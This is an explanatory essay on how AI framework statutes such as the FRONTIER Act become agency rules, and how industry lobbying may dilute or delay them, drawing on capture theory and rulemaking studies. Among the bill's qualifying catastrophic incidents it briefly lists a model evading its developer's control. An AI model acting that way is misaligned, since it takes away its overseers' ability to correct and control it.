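# How principles-based AI legislation would fare in agency rulemaking under industry pressure

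## How a framework statute becomes binding rules

Legislatures often regulate a technical industry in two stages. They first pass a framework statute that sets goals, states broad duties and names an enforcer. An agency or standards body later writes the detailed requirements, in a process lawyers call rulemaking. Much of American financial and environmental law took shape this way, and several AI bills now follow the pattern. Its defenders point out that legislators lack the time and technical knowledge to write test procedures, and that an agency can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law. Critics worry about the period between the statute and the rule, which can last for years and which few voters follow. The companies that the rules will cover have the most at stake during this period and know the most about the subject.

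A principles-based AI law could therefore produce binding requirements that are weaker, or arrive later, than its text suggests. The evidence on whether industry pressure would cause this, and how often, is patchy. Changes that companies win do not always harm the public. For example, a developer may know that a proposed test measures the wrong thing, and an agency that drops the test for that reason has corrected a mistake.

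By September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill while OpenAI lobbied Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). One idea in the Senate was a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Somebody would later have to decide which steps are reasonable. California has already passed a law with a similar gap, SB 813, which leaves a state agency to designate the private organizations that will assess the risks of new frontier models (LaCasse, 2026).

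### What the FRONTIER Act leaves open

Among federal bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, shows the structure best. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a wider discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its duties grow with the developer's size and are heaviest for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

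A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the government, to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single qualifying incident. Qualifying incidents include help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

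This is principles-based regulation because it states an outcome without prescribing the steps. It also requires a comparison of benefits and risks without giving a method for making it. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits worth $20 billion and a one-in-ten chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes if assessors simply compare expected values. The same model could fail under a rule that required extra weight for mass-casualty outcomes, or one that counted only benefits a safer model could not deliver. All of these readings seem to fit the words of the bill, and the choice between them would matter more to a developer than almost anything in the statute.

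The job of choosing falls to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, a deadline that few agencies would find easy, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations:

- minimum requirements for "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers set out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk;
- rules for licensing and overseeing verifiers, including conflict-of-interest requirements, minimum requirements for assessments and grounds for revoking a license;
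- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or to a framework is large enough to trigger further duties.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this as "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority," and the list of subjects is short. But the licensing rule would settle much of what "acceptable" means in practice, because each license applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. The modification criteria also matter, because developers must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model. A broad definition of a minor change would mean fewer reports.

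Some of the bill's duties depend on agency rules more than others. A "large" developer (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) must publish a framework and comply with it within a year of enactment, whether or not the agency has issued its minimum requirements. Developers must also hire a verifier, but only within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on work. No verifier can be licensed without a licensing rule, and the bill supplies no default standard to apply in the meantime, so a late licensing rule would do far more damage than a late framework rule.

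Lawyers could exploit two gaps in the text. First, the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the published frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", but the framework clause in section 4 lists its own contents and doesn't mention the agency's minimum requirements, and its penalty covers violations of "this section". A court might well read the two sections together, but a company resisting a demanding rule could argue that its framework need not meet those requirements. Second, a very large developer faces fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or withholding reports, but no fine for falling short of the central standard, "acceptable levels", as such. Whether a developer must fix the problems a verifier finds may depend on a line directing the Under Secretary to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action" in the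 licensing rule, and that line doesn't specify whose corrective action it means.

The Under Secretary may also raise, by regulation, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine who is covered. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no power to lower them, even though the criteria in the same subsection include "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less computing, which is normally a reason to lower a computing threshold. Only Congress could lower the thresholds, and it is unclear whether a later Under Secretary could even repeal an earlier increase.

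Emergency orders, by contrast, need no rulemaking. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, and could then challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison. This is the strongest power in the bill, and companies could not weaken it by commenting on a proposed rule. But it is meant for crises and would not settle what developers must do the rest of the time.

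The July bill would also preempt, or displace, some state law. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The June discussion draft had limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July clause has no expiry date or delayed start. State duties could therefore fall away on enactment, a year before the federal framework duty begins and even longer before verification does. The clause also protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, not only developers above the federal thresholds. A company that escaped the federal duties because a threshold was raised would remain free of the state ones.

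Congress may not pass any of this. The FRONTIER Act had seen no action by early September beyond its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's page for the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 1 July Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, said Congress needed a workable framework by the end of the year (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). By 16 September he would not commit to a date for a committee vote on a bipartisan AI proposal and thought it might slip to 2027, according to a blog post by Mark (2026), *No AI regulation until next year*. That same day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". A day later, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the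 summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of the month the Senate talks had stalled too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

No report of a committee vote on H.R. 9925 has appeared since, so the bill is probably still pending as of early December 2026. If it does not pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and its text could well change. The June draft had already drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

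### Statutes that settle more themselves

A bill can delegate less than this, or delegate differently. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a U.S. House bill, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, to write disclosure rules within a year. The bill itself lists eight kinds of information that the rules must include, among them the sources of training data, the model's foreseen limitations, its performance on benchmarks and the computing power used to train it. Some of the wording is soft ("sufficiently detailed summary", "broad description"), but an FTC rule that left out training data would plainly breach the statute. The FTC could also raise or lower the coverage thresholds.

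The weakness of H.R. 8094 is that its disclosure duties would not bind any company until 90 days after the FTC issued the rules, so a company that opposed those duties would gain from every month of delay. A developer could win more on substance under the FRONTIER Act, because the statute specifies so little of its central standard, but the framework duty would still take effect on schedule.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which became law in 2025, put most duties in the statute. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, observes that these laws and other state measures share a core of implementing and publishing safety frameworks. California's technology department can recommend changes to the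 definitions in SB 53, but the legislature has to enact them. New York leaves somewhat more to an office in its financial regulator.

That design gives companies fewer chances to reshape the law after it passes. The drawback is that both statutes let the developer choose much of what its framework contains, so they have little substantive safety standard to dilute. Some of the lobbying also happens earlier, in the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would displace much of this state law if it passed, and the Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as the preemption clause's targets. Congress has resisted broader preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

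### The path of a federal rule

Both House bills would require the agency to follow section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, the part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 that sets out notice and comment. Suppose the FRONTIER Act passes and the Under Secretary starts work on the licensing rule.

Agency staff gather information, sometimes by publishing a request for it, and write a draft. During these months anyone may meet them, send them data or suggest wording. The 1946 Act neither forbids such contacts nor requires the agency to record them, although some agencies keep logs under their own policies. A graduate student is as free to contact the staff as an AI company is, but the staff would need to learn from developers how they run their dangerous-capability tests.

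If the draft rule counts as significant, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews such rules before publication. Executive Order 12866, signed in 1993, allows 90 days for the review and permits extensions. During the review, other departments comment on the draft, and outside parties may request meetings with OIRA, which publishes a list of the meetings and attendees. A 2025 executive order extended the review to independent commissions, so the FTC's rules under H.R. 8094 would go through the same process.

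The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. This is often the general public's first look at the text. The notice opens a comment period, commonly 30 to 60 days, in which anyone may file comments. Companies can ask for changes to the rule or more time to comment, and many keep meeting with officials during this period. The agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant points when it issues the rule. This requirement gives a long technical objection more weight than a thousand form letters, because staff have to work out an answer that a judge may later read.

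An agency may skip the proposal and the comments if it finds "good cause", and the FRONTIER Act leaves that exception in place. An official facing a 180-day deadline might be tempted to use it, but courts read the exception narrowly, so a rule issued that way would have an obvious legal weakness.

After the comments close, staff revise the text and OIRA reviews it again, giving outside parties another chance to request meetings. The agency can make changes at this stage, but if the final rule departs too far from what the public could have foreseen in the proposal, the agency has to propose it again, whether the rule has become much stricter or much looser. A major rule ordinarily takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, and companies can use the interval to petition for reconsideration or ask for later compliance dates.

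Congress can also cancel a new rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The resolution needs only simple majorities if the Senate acts within a limited period, and the President must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. Opponents of a rule therefore lobby a second time, before a Congress whose membership may have changed since it passed the statute. In 2001 Congress canceled a workplace ergonomics rule this way after the Labor Department had worked on it for about a decade. An agency may not reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form without new legislation. If the statute set a deadline for the rule, the agency gets another year to write a different one.

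A party injured by the rule can also sue. Courts mainly apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which they strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning or support for it is inadequate. A judge can suspend the rule during the case, so even an unsuccessful suit may delay it. Supporters of the rule can sue too, most often to force an agency to act after it has missed a deadline.

### Four outcomes, and the trouble with measuring one of them

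Pressure along this path can affect a rule in four ways. Dilution is a reduction in the rule's scope, stringency or enforceability from one text to a later one, whether or not the change was wrong. Delay is the time by which the rule misses its statutory deadline or, if the statute sets none, the time from enactment to binding effect. The agency may also never issue the rule. Finally, a court may strike down all or part of the rule after the agency issues it, and cancellation by Congress has much the same effect.

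Avoiding one of these outcomes can cause another. An agency that expects a lawsuit may spend an extra year on its economic analysis, or drop the provision most likely to provoke the suit, and the rule that survives in court is then recorded as late or diluted. A count of court defeats alone would make that agency look successful. Delay and non-issuance are also hard to tell apart, because a rule that is six years late looks like an abandoned one until the agency publishes or withdraws it. The share of rules counted as "never issued" therefore depends on the cut-off date researchers choose.

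Dilution is the hardest of the four to measure because it exists only relative to an earlier text. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires verifiers to report at least once every six months and lets the licensing rule require more frequent reports. The agency's staff draft might set an interval of two months, the published proposal three, and the final rule four.

| Baseline | Interval in the baseline text | Final rule | Apparent result |
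|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 6 months | 4 months | Stricter than Congress required |
| Staff draft | 2 months | 4 months | Half as many reports |
| Published proposal | 3 months | 4 months | A quarter fewer reports |

All three rows describe the same rule. An industry lawyer would cite the top row and an advocacy group the middle one, and both would be reporting the facts accurately.

Each baseline also has limits. The statute is useful only where it is specific. A researcher could check an FTC rule under H.R. 8094 against the eight listed items, but an agency could claim that almost any licensing rule delivers "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so a researcher using that phrase as the baseline would find little or no dilution, however lenient the rule. The staff draft is the closest to what the agency wanted before most of the pressure arrived, but it is often unavailable,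 and companies may have met with staff before it was written. For significant rules, Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to disclose the substantive changes they make between sending a draft to OIRA and publishing it, so researchers can recover part of the early history.

The published proposal is the easiest baseline for researchers to obtain, but comparing it with the final rule can understate or overstate how much the agency conceded. The comparison misses any concessions that companies won in meetings before publication. An agency that expects to bargain may also propose a stricter rule than it wants, so the comparison will show a retreat even though the agency gave up nothing it cared about.

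Comparing the two texts also does not show why a rule changed. The interval in the example might have gone from three months to four because verifiers showed that a sound assessment takes fourteen weeks, which would make the rule less strict but probably better. It might also have changed because developers wanted fewer reports. To find out which, a researcher has to read the comments, the meeting records and the agency's stated reasons as well.

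## Theories of why agencies weaken, delay or keep a rule

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for writing AI law as principles. It treats specificity as a matter of degree that can vary between requirements. For example, "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle and a 70-mile-an-hour limit is a rule, and a traffic code could sensibly contain both.

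For the most advanced AI systems, Schuett and colleagues would begin with a broad duty, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside assessors would watch closely how developers meet it, while the government urgently builds up its own expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific as good practice emerges. The researchers worked through nine safety practices from a 2023 British government list and concluded that most requirements should stay abstract for now. For example, the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was young and experts disagreed about which safeguards should follow which result, so a detailed rule could easily prescribe the wrong thing. The researchers thought regulators could already write specific rules for a few matters, such as the categories of information that developers report about their models.

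The argument depends on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly;
- many safety practices are immature;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

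If any of these is wrong, Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better.

A regulator's lack of expertise is a reason to prefer principles, since an agency that doesn't know the right test can't write it down. But principles only restrain a company if the agency can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Schuett and colleagues therefore want expertise built up urgently and suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. They say less about company influence, but they warn regulators to be aware of capture and would leave more of the detail to the regulator where companies dominate the standards body. They also concede that poor incentives don't clearly favor either approach, because a company can exploit a vague principle or game a precise rule.

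*From Principles to Rules* doesn't examine the politics of turning principles into more specific rules. Each step would need another rulemaking, and by then developers would have built their procedures around their own reading of the principle. They could argue, perhaps correctly, that switching to a different reading would be expensive. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* also supports giving officials wide discretion over these companies, but only because its author thinks no other form of regulation would work.

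### Organized companies and one-sided information

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes tend to organize better than large groups with small ones. Suppose a rule would cost five developers $200 million a year each and would be worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend a $10 benefit, especially one they would get anyway if other people did the work.

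Olson's theory has trouble explaining why Congress ever passes such laws, as it did with the environmental statutes of the 1970s. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that they pass when a skilled politician uses a scandal or crisis to mobilize the public for a while. If Wilson was right, industry's advantage over the public should return when people stop paying attention, which may be about when the agency starts writing the rule.

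By contrast, the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and use it to keep competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. On this view, a captured agency might keep a demanding rule because it protects established companies from rivals that can't afford to comply. OpenAI's lobbying for mandatory national requirements would fit this theory, but it would also fit a sincere worry about safety or a wish to escape state laws. The FRONTIER Act is a poor barrier against small entrants, however, since its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers.

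*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how the knowledge gap matters even if every official is honest.

A company usually can't raise an objection in court that nobody raised during the comment period, so its lawyers file every objection they can think of, and the procedure doesn't penalize them for excess. Agency staff spend months answering the submissions, while groups that can't pay experts to read them drop out. Eventually the agency hears detailed criticism from only one side. Wagner called this information capture, and it should both delay and weaken rules.

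A defender of industry comments could accept much of this and still regard the concessions as corrections. On this view, companies submit most of the information because they have most of it, and an agency that ignored them would write worse rules.

But even accurate comments can weaken a rule too much. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes, five that make it too strict and five that make it too lax. Companies have an incentive to document the mistakes that cost them money and keep quiet about the others. If the agency fixes only the mistakes it hears about, every change will correct a real error, but the final rule will still be laxer than one a well-informed agency would have written. Academic researchers, insurers or rival companies might point out the remaining mistakes if they have the data and the time.

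### Britain's test of principles

A principle can also weaken after rulemaking, when officials apply it. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) studied this problem at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator. The FSA had 11 broad Principles for Business, but its handbook also contained several thousand pages of more detailed material.

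Black, a law professor, identified seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation, which concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. Several are relevant to dilution. Officials often give a general principle a precise meaning that appears in no rulebook. For example, the rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market didn't specify how many shares a new company must offer the public, but the exchange expected at least 10%. Anyone who compared only the published texts would miss a change to that minimum.

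Principles can work against companies too. A firm that can't predict what the regulator will accept may do more than it needs to comply. Principles also let a regulator punish conduct that no rule-writer foresaw. Traders at Citigroup sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought some back at lower prices, which broke no specific rule. In 2005 the FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up nearly £10 million in profit, relying on two principles alone.

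That kind of enforcement needs political support. An inspector with a detailed rule can tell a company what size its fire doors must be, but an inspector with a principle has to persuade the company to accept a view of what "a safe system of work" requires, which the company may contest. A regulator without political backing may avoid that dispute, a problem that the scholar Christine Parker called the "compliance trap". Very harsh enforcement, however, frightens firms into demanding detailed rules. Black's last paradox is that principles can help build trust between regulator and firm but work only where some trust already exists.

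The financial crisis tested these ideas. In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), Black compared how the FSA had regulated retail finance and the big banks' wholesale business. In retail finance, it enforced the principle of treating customers fairly by requiring firms to achieve six outcomes. Firms had to send mystery shoppers to check on their own sales staff, and to show that they treated customers fairly at every stage from product design to after-sales service. The FSA was far less intrusive in the wholesale business, where it checked that the banks had suitable procedures and largely left business strategy to management.

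Black's explanation is mainly political. Retail customers vote, and the FSA could point to a long history of mis-selling scandals. Politicians feared losing wholesale banking to New York. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chair during the crisis, told a parliamentary committee that all the pressure had been to make regulation more "light touch". After the crisis the FSA kept its 11 principles and supervised large banks much harder. Supervisory staff grew by 30%. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, remarked that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles." Between October 2008 and January 2010 the FSA interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts at financial firms and rejected 25.

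Comparing the FSA's retail and wholesale regulation is useful because the agency and its principles were the same while the political pressure differed. But the comparison covers only one agency, and retail and wholesale finance differ in other ways. Black also noted that detailed rules did little better in the crisis. She thought the FSA had arguably not been principles-based enough, since it never used its intensive retail methods on the banks. AI seems closer to the wholesale case, because governments compete for developers and worry about losing them.

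### Why an agency might hold its ground

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can anticipate some of this pressure and design agency procedures to deal with it. Once an agency has drifted from what Congress wanted, correcting it takes a new statute, and anyone who likes the drift can try to block the bill. So legislators use procedure to give their supporters early warning and an advantage in the argument, for example by deciding who carries the burden of proof. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast called this stacking the deck.

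The theory that legislators use procedure to control agencies predicts that a final rule will stay close to the bargain behind the statute. This protects the public only if its allies were strong when the law passed. The FRONTIER Act seems to favor both sides, since its demanding test for would-be verifiers favors caution and its power to change the coverage thresholds in only one direction favors developers. The theory also assumes that there was a bargain to preserve. If legislators chose "acceptable levels" because they couldn't agree on anything more definite, the procedures have little to enforce.

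Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist who once reviewed agency rules at OIRA, thinks this account gives agencies too little credit. She explained in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), an interview about her book *Bending the Rules*, that officials have their own views about policy and run the procedures day to day. They choose how to write a proposal, whom to consult and when to publish. Potter found that agencies wrote longer and less readable proposed rules when interest groups were watching closely and a court was likely to hear a challenge. A politician or judge needs more time and expertise to attack a rule like that.

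Potter also followed a rule on calorie labels in restaurants for about six years. Congress had ordered it in the Affordable Care Act, officials at the Food and Drug Administration believed in it, and the pizza industry fought it. The final rule of 2014 covered cinemas and alcoholic drinks, which the 2011 proposal had left out, but restaurants didn't have to comply until 2018. An agency can therefore avoid weakening a rule and still deliver it late. Officials may even delay a rule deliberately while they wait for a friendlier Congress or president. They may also soften a rule so that it survives in court.

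A long technical proposal may deter a member of Congress, but a large AI developer can hire people to read it. A small advocacy group often can't, so the agency may end up with the one-sided comments that Wagner described. The tactics Potter describes also protect whatever the agency wants. The FRONTIER Act would put its new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, whose traditional job is to promote American business, and officials there might use the same tactics to defend a lenient rule.

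### Hiring the regulator

Another response to a weak agency is to let private bodies do the technical work. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers partly resemble it. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Each company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the government audits their results and can revoke their licenses. Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and Clark is a founder of Anthropic.

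This would give companies fewer chances to lobby over technical details in a public rulemaking. They could still lobby over the outcomes and the licensing rule, and afterwards they would be the verifier's paying customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator might help its clients cheat to win their business. They hope that audits and rivals will expose such cheating, and point out that a government could watch five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand companies.

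That advantage shrinks when there are only a few companies to watch. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that two or three developers could support a competitive market of verifiers. A verifier with three clients might not survive losing one, and officials would hesitate to revoke its license if no other verifier could take on its clients. Oversight of such intermediaries has failed before. Before the 2008 crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were not liable for their errors, and the Federal Aviation Administration lacked the money to oversee Boeing's 737 MAX properly.

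*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise warns that requiring the use of verifiers without sound institutional design leaves oversight open to capture. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222 in June 2026, creating a pilot program for verification organizations. The program may provide some evidence on this risk.

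### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require more evidence to call a rule captured than the fact that a company liked the result, which is often all that people rely on. A researcher must first state what the public interest required, in enough detail for others to dispute it. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that baseline and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should.

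The FSA's treatment of the banks shows how hard it is to prove capture. With hindsight, most people would accept closer supervision as the baseline for judging the FSA. But Turner blamed its light supervision on politicians and on a belief in self-correcting markets that independent economists shared. To show capture, a researcher would also need evidence that the banks had brought about the light supervision, for instance by lobbying those politicians. Black's account is stronger evidence of weak supervision than of capture.

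The baseline would be the hardest part for AI. With a statutory standard as vague as the FRONTIER Act's, a researcher would have to defend a view of how much risk is acceptable before calling any licensing rule captured. Someone who thinks industry comments correct bad rules faces a similar burden, since a correction also needs a standard of what was right. Most studies measure something easier, such as whether a rule moved towards what companies asked for. The theories can still be wrong about that:

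| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated interests (Olson) | Rules weaken most when few outsiders are watching | Obscure rules hold up as well as famous ones |
| Regulation as a barrier (Stigler) | Large companies defend costly rules that hurt rivals more | Agencies keep rules that mainly burden large companies, over their objections |
| Information capture (Wagner) | One-sided, technical comments bring delay and concessions | Concessions are as common when public groups comment equally |
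| Correction of errors | Companies win where independent experts agree with them | Companies win as often where those experts disagree |
| Principles under pressure (Black) | Enforcement of a principle softens when political support falls | Enforcement stays constant as support changes |
| Procedural control (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast) | Final rules stay near the original bargain | Rules follow later shifts in power under unchanged procedures |
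| Agency mission (Potter) | Committed agencies use procedure to protect a rule's substance | Such agencies use these tactics and concede just as much |
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Well-audited private regulators meet public goals | Companies move to lenient ones, which keep their licenses despite audits |

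## Statistical studies of comments and lobbying meetings

Since the 1990s, political scientists have tried to measure how often federal agencies give companies what they ask for. Most compare a proposed rule with the final one and check whether the changes match what commenters wanted.

The first statistical studies found little evidence that industry had captured agency rulemaking. Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined the comments on eleven rules from three federal agencies. Businesses filed most of the comments at two of the agencies, but Golden found no undue business influence. The agencies seldom changed a rule much, and when commenters disagreed, the agencies tended to side with supporters of the proposal. In 2002, David Nixon and colleagues found much the same at the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues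 note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). With only eleven rules, however, Golden's study could easily have missed a modest business advantage.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee came to the opposite conclusion in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They studied almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Coders read each comment and recorded whether its author wanted more government regulation than the agency had proposed, less, or about the same. They also compared each rule's proposed and final texts and recorded which way the rule had moved. The researchers then tested whether the rules had moved in the direction business commenters wanted, the direction other commenters wanted, or both.

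The rules followed only the business commenters. The match was closer when businesses filed a larger share of the comments, as Wagner's theory of information capture would predict.

The sample averages about 50 comments per rule, so these were probably routine rules that few people outside the industry noticed. The coding also ignores the size of a change, so deleting a duplicate form counts as the same move towards less regulation as deleting a rule's main safety test. And an agency may have softened a rule for its own reasons, such as a mistake its engineers found after publication, in which case it would have made the change even if the companies hadn't asked.

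Stuart Shapiro counted individual issues instead of whole rules in *When Will They Listen?*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. He found that agencies writing rules with large economic effects made a change on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies answered objections to their legal authority in much more detail than other comments but rarely changed the policy in response.

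### Lobbying outside the comment file

In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), Susan Webb Yackee looked for influence before the proposal stage in 19 rules from seven transportation agencies. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency describes a problem and invites comments before drafting anything. Yackee's team used the notices to identify people who were active early and telephoned a sample of them, of whom 133 agreed to take part. When asked whether they had also communicated privately with officials about the rule, 49 of the 126 who answered said they had, most of them face to face.

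Coders gave a rule +1 if the proposal expanded the government's role compared with the advance notice, −1 if it reduced that role and 0 if it did neither. They scored each commenter's wishes on the same scale, and a commenter counted as successful if the two scores matched. When an agency abandoned a plan to regulate, the rule scored −1, so every commenter who had wanted less regulation counted as successful.

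By this measure, 91 of the 133 commenters succeeded. Of these, 68 had wanted less regulation and 23 had wanted more. Private contact raised the estimated chance of success from 58% to 82%, after Yackee controlled for whether Congress had required the advance notice and whether the White House had reviewed the proposal. The association between private contact and success looked stronger on the seven rules that agencies withdrew, but that result is based on 41 people.

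Businesses made only 31% of the private contacts. Government bodies, mostly state transportation departments, made 39%, and everyone else, including public interest groups and academics, made 31%. Businesses also rated their own influence lower than the other two groups rated theirs. Industry therefore did not monopolize private access at these agencies. It could come closer to doing so in AI, since every state employs road engineers but few employ anyone who has worked on a frontier model. Industry's share of access may also differ between programs. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the dockets for the federal standards on toxic air emissions, where industry had far more at stake than anyone else.

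Yackee's result is only suggestive. Everyone who commented on the same rule shared its outcome, so the 133 commenters provide only 19 outcomes. Rules that begin with an advance notice are also unusual. Between 1995 and 2006, agencies issued 6,146 final rules and began only 647 rules with an advance notice, sometimes because they wanted outside advice. Lobbyists may also have called officials more readily when they knew the officials agreed with them. People with private contacts were also 52% more likely to share data or scientific studies, so it is hard to tell whether the agencies responded to access or to information.

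The White House review gives groups another chance to lobby after the agency has finished writing the rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. They used software to compare the text each agency sent to OIRA with the text it later published. Earlier researchers had relied on OIRA's own record of whether a rule changed, which counts even a moved comma as a change. Groups choose which rules to lobby on, and may choose ones that would have changed anyway, so Haeder and Yackee modeled that choice first and then estimated the effect of lobbying on the text.

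More lobbying was associated with more change to rules. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Haeder and Yackee had expected OIRA to respond most when all the lobbyists wanted the same thing, since it could then help one side without angering another. That can't be the whole explanation if public interest groups have no effect when they lobby alone. But they may have done so on too few rules for the analysis to detect an effect.

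Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, reports that the text of rules that attracted lobbying changed by 18% on average, which is a lot for documents that the agency considered finished. But the software measured only the amount of change, so the edits could have made a rule weaker, stricter or just clearer. Haeder and Yackee supplement the statistics with two examples in which lobbying seemed to have influenced the content. They also cite an official audit of 11 rules from the early 2000s. For seven of those rules, at least some of the White House's recommendations resembled those of outside parties, although the auditors didn't conclude that lobbying had caused this.

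In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, counted the participants in these meetings from OIRA's published records. *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% came from regulated industries and 12% from public interest groups. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29% more likely to change. Of the reviews that involved lobbying, 12% took longer than the 120 days that the center thinks the executive order allows.

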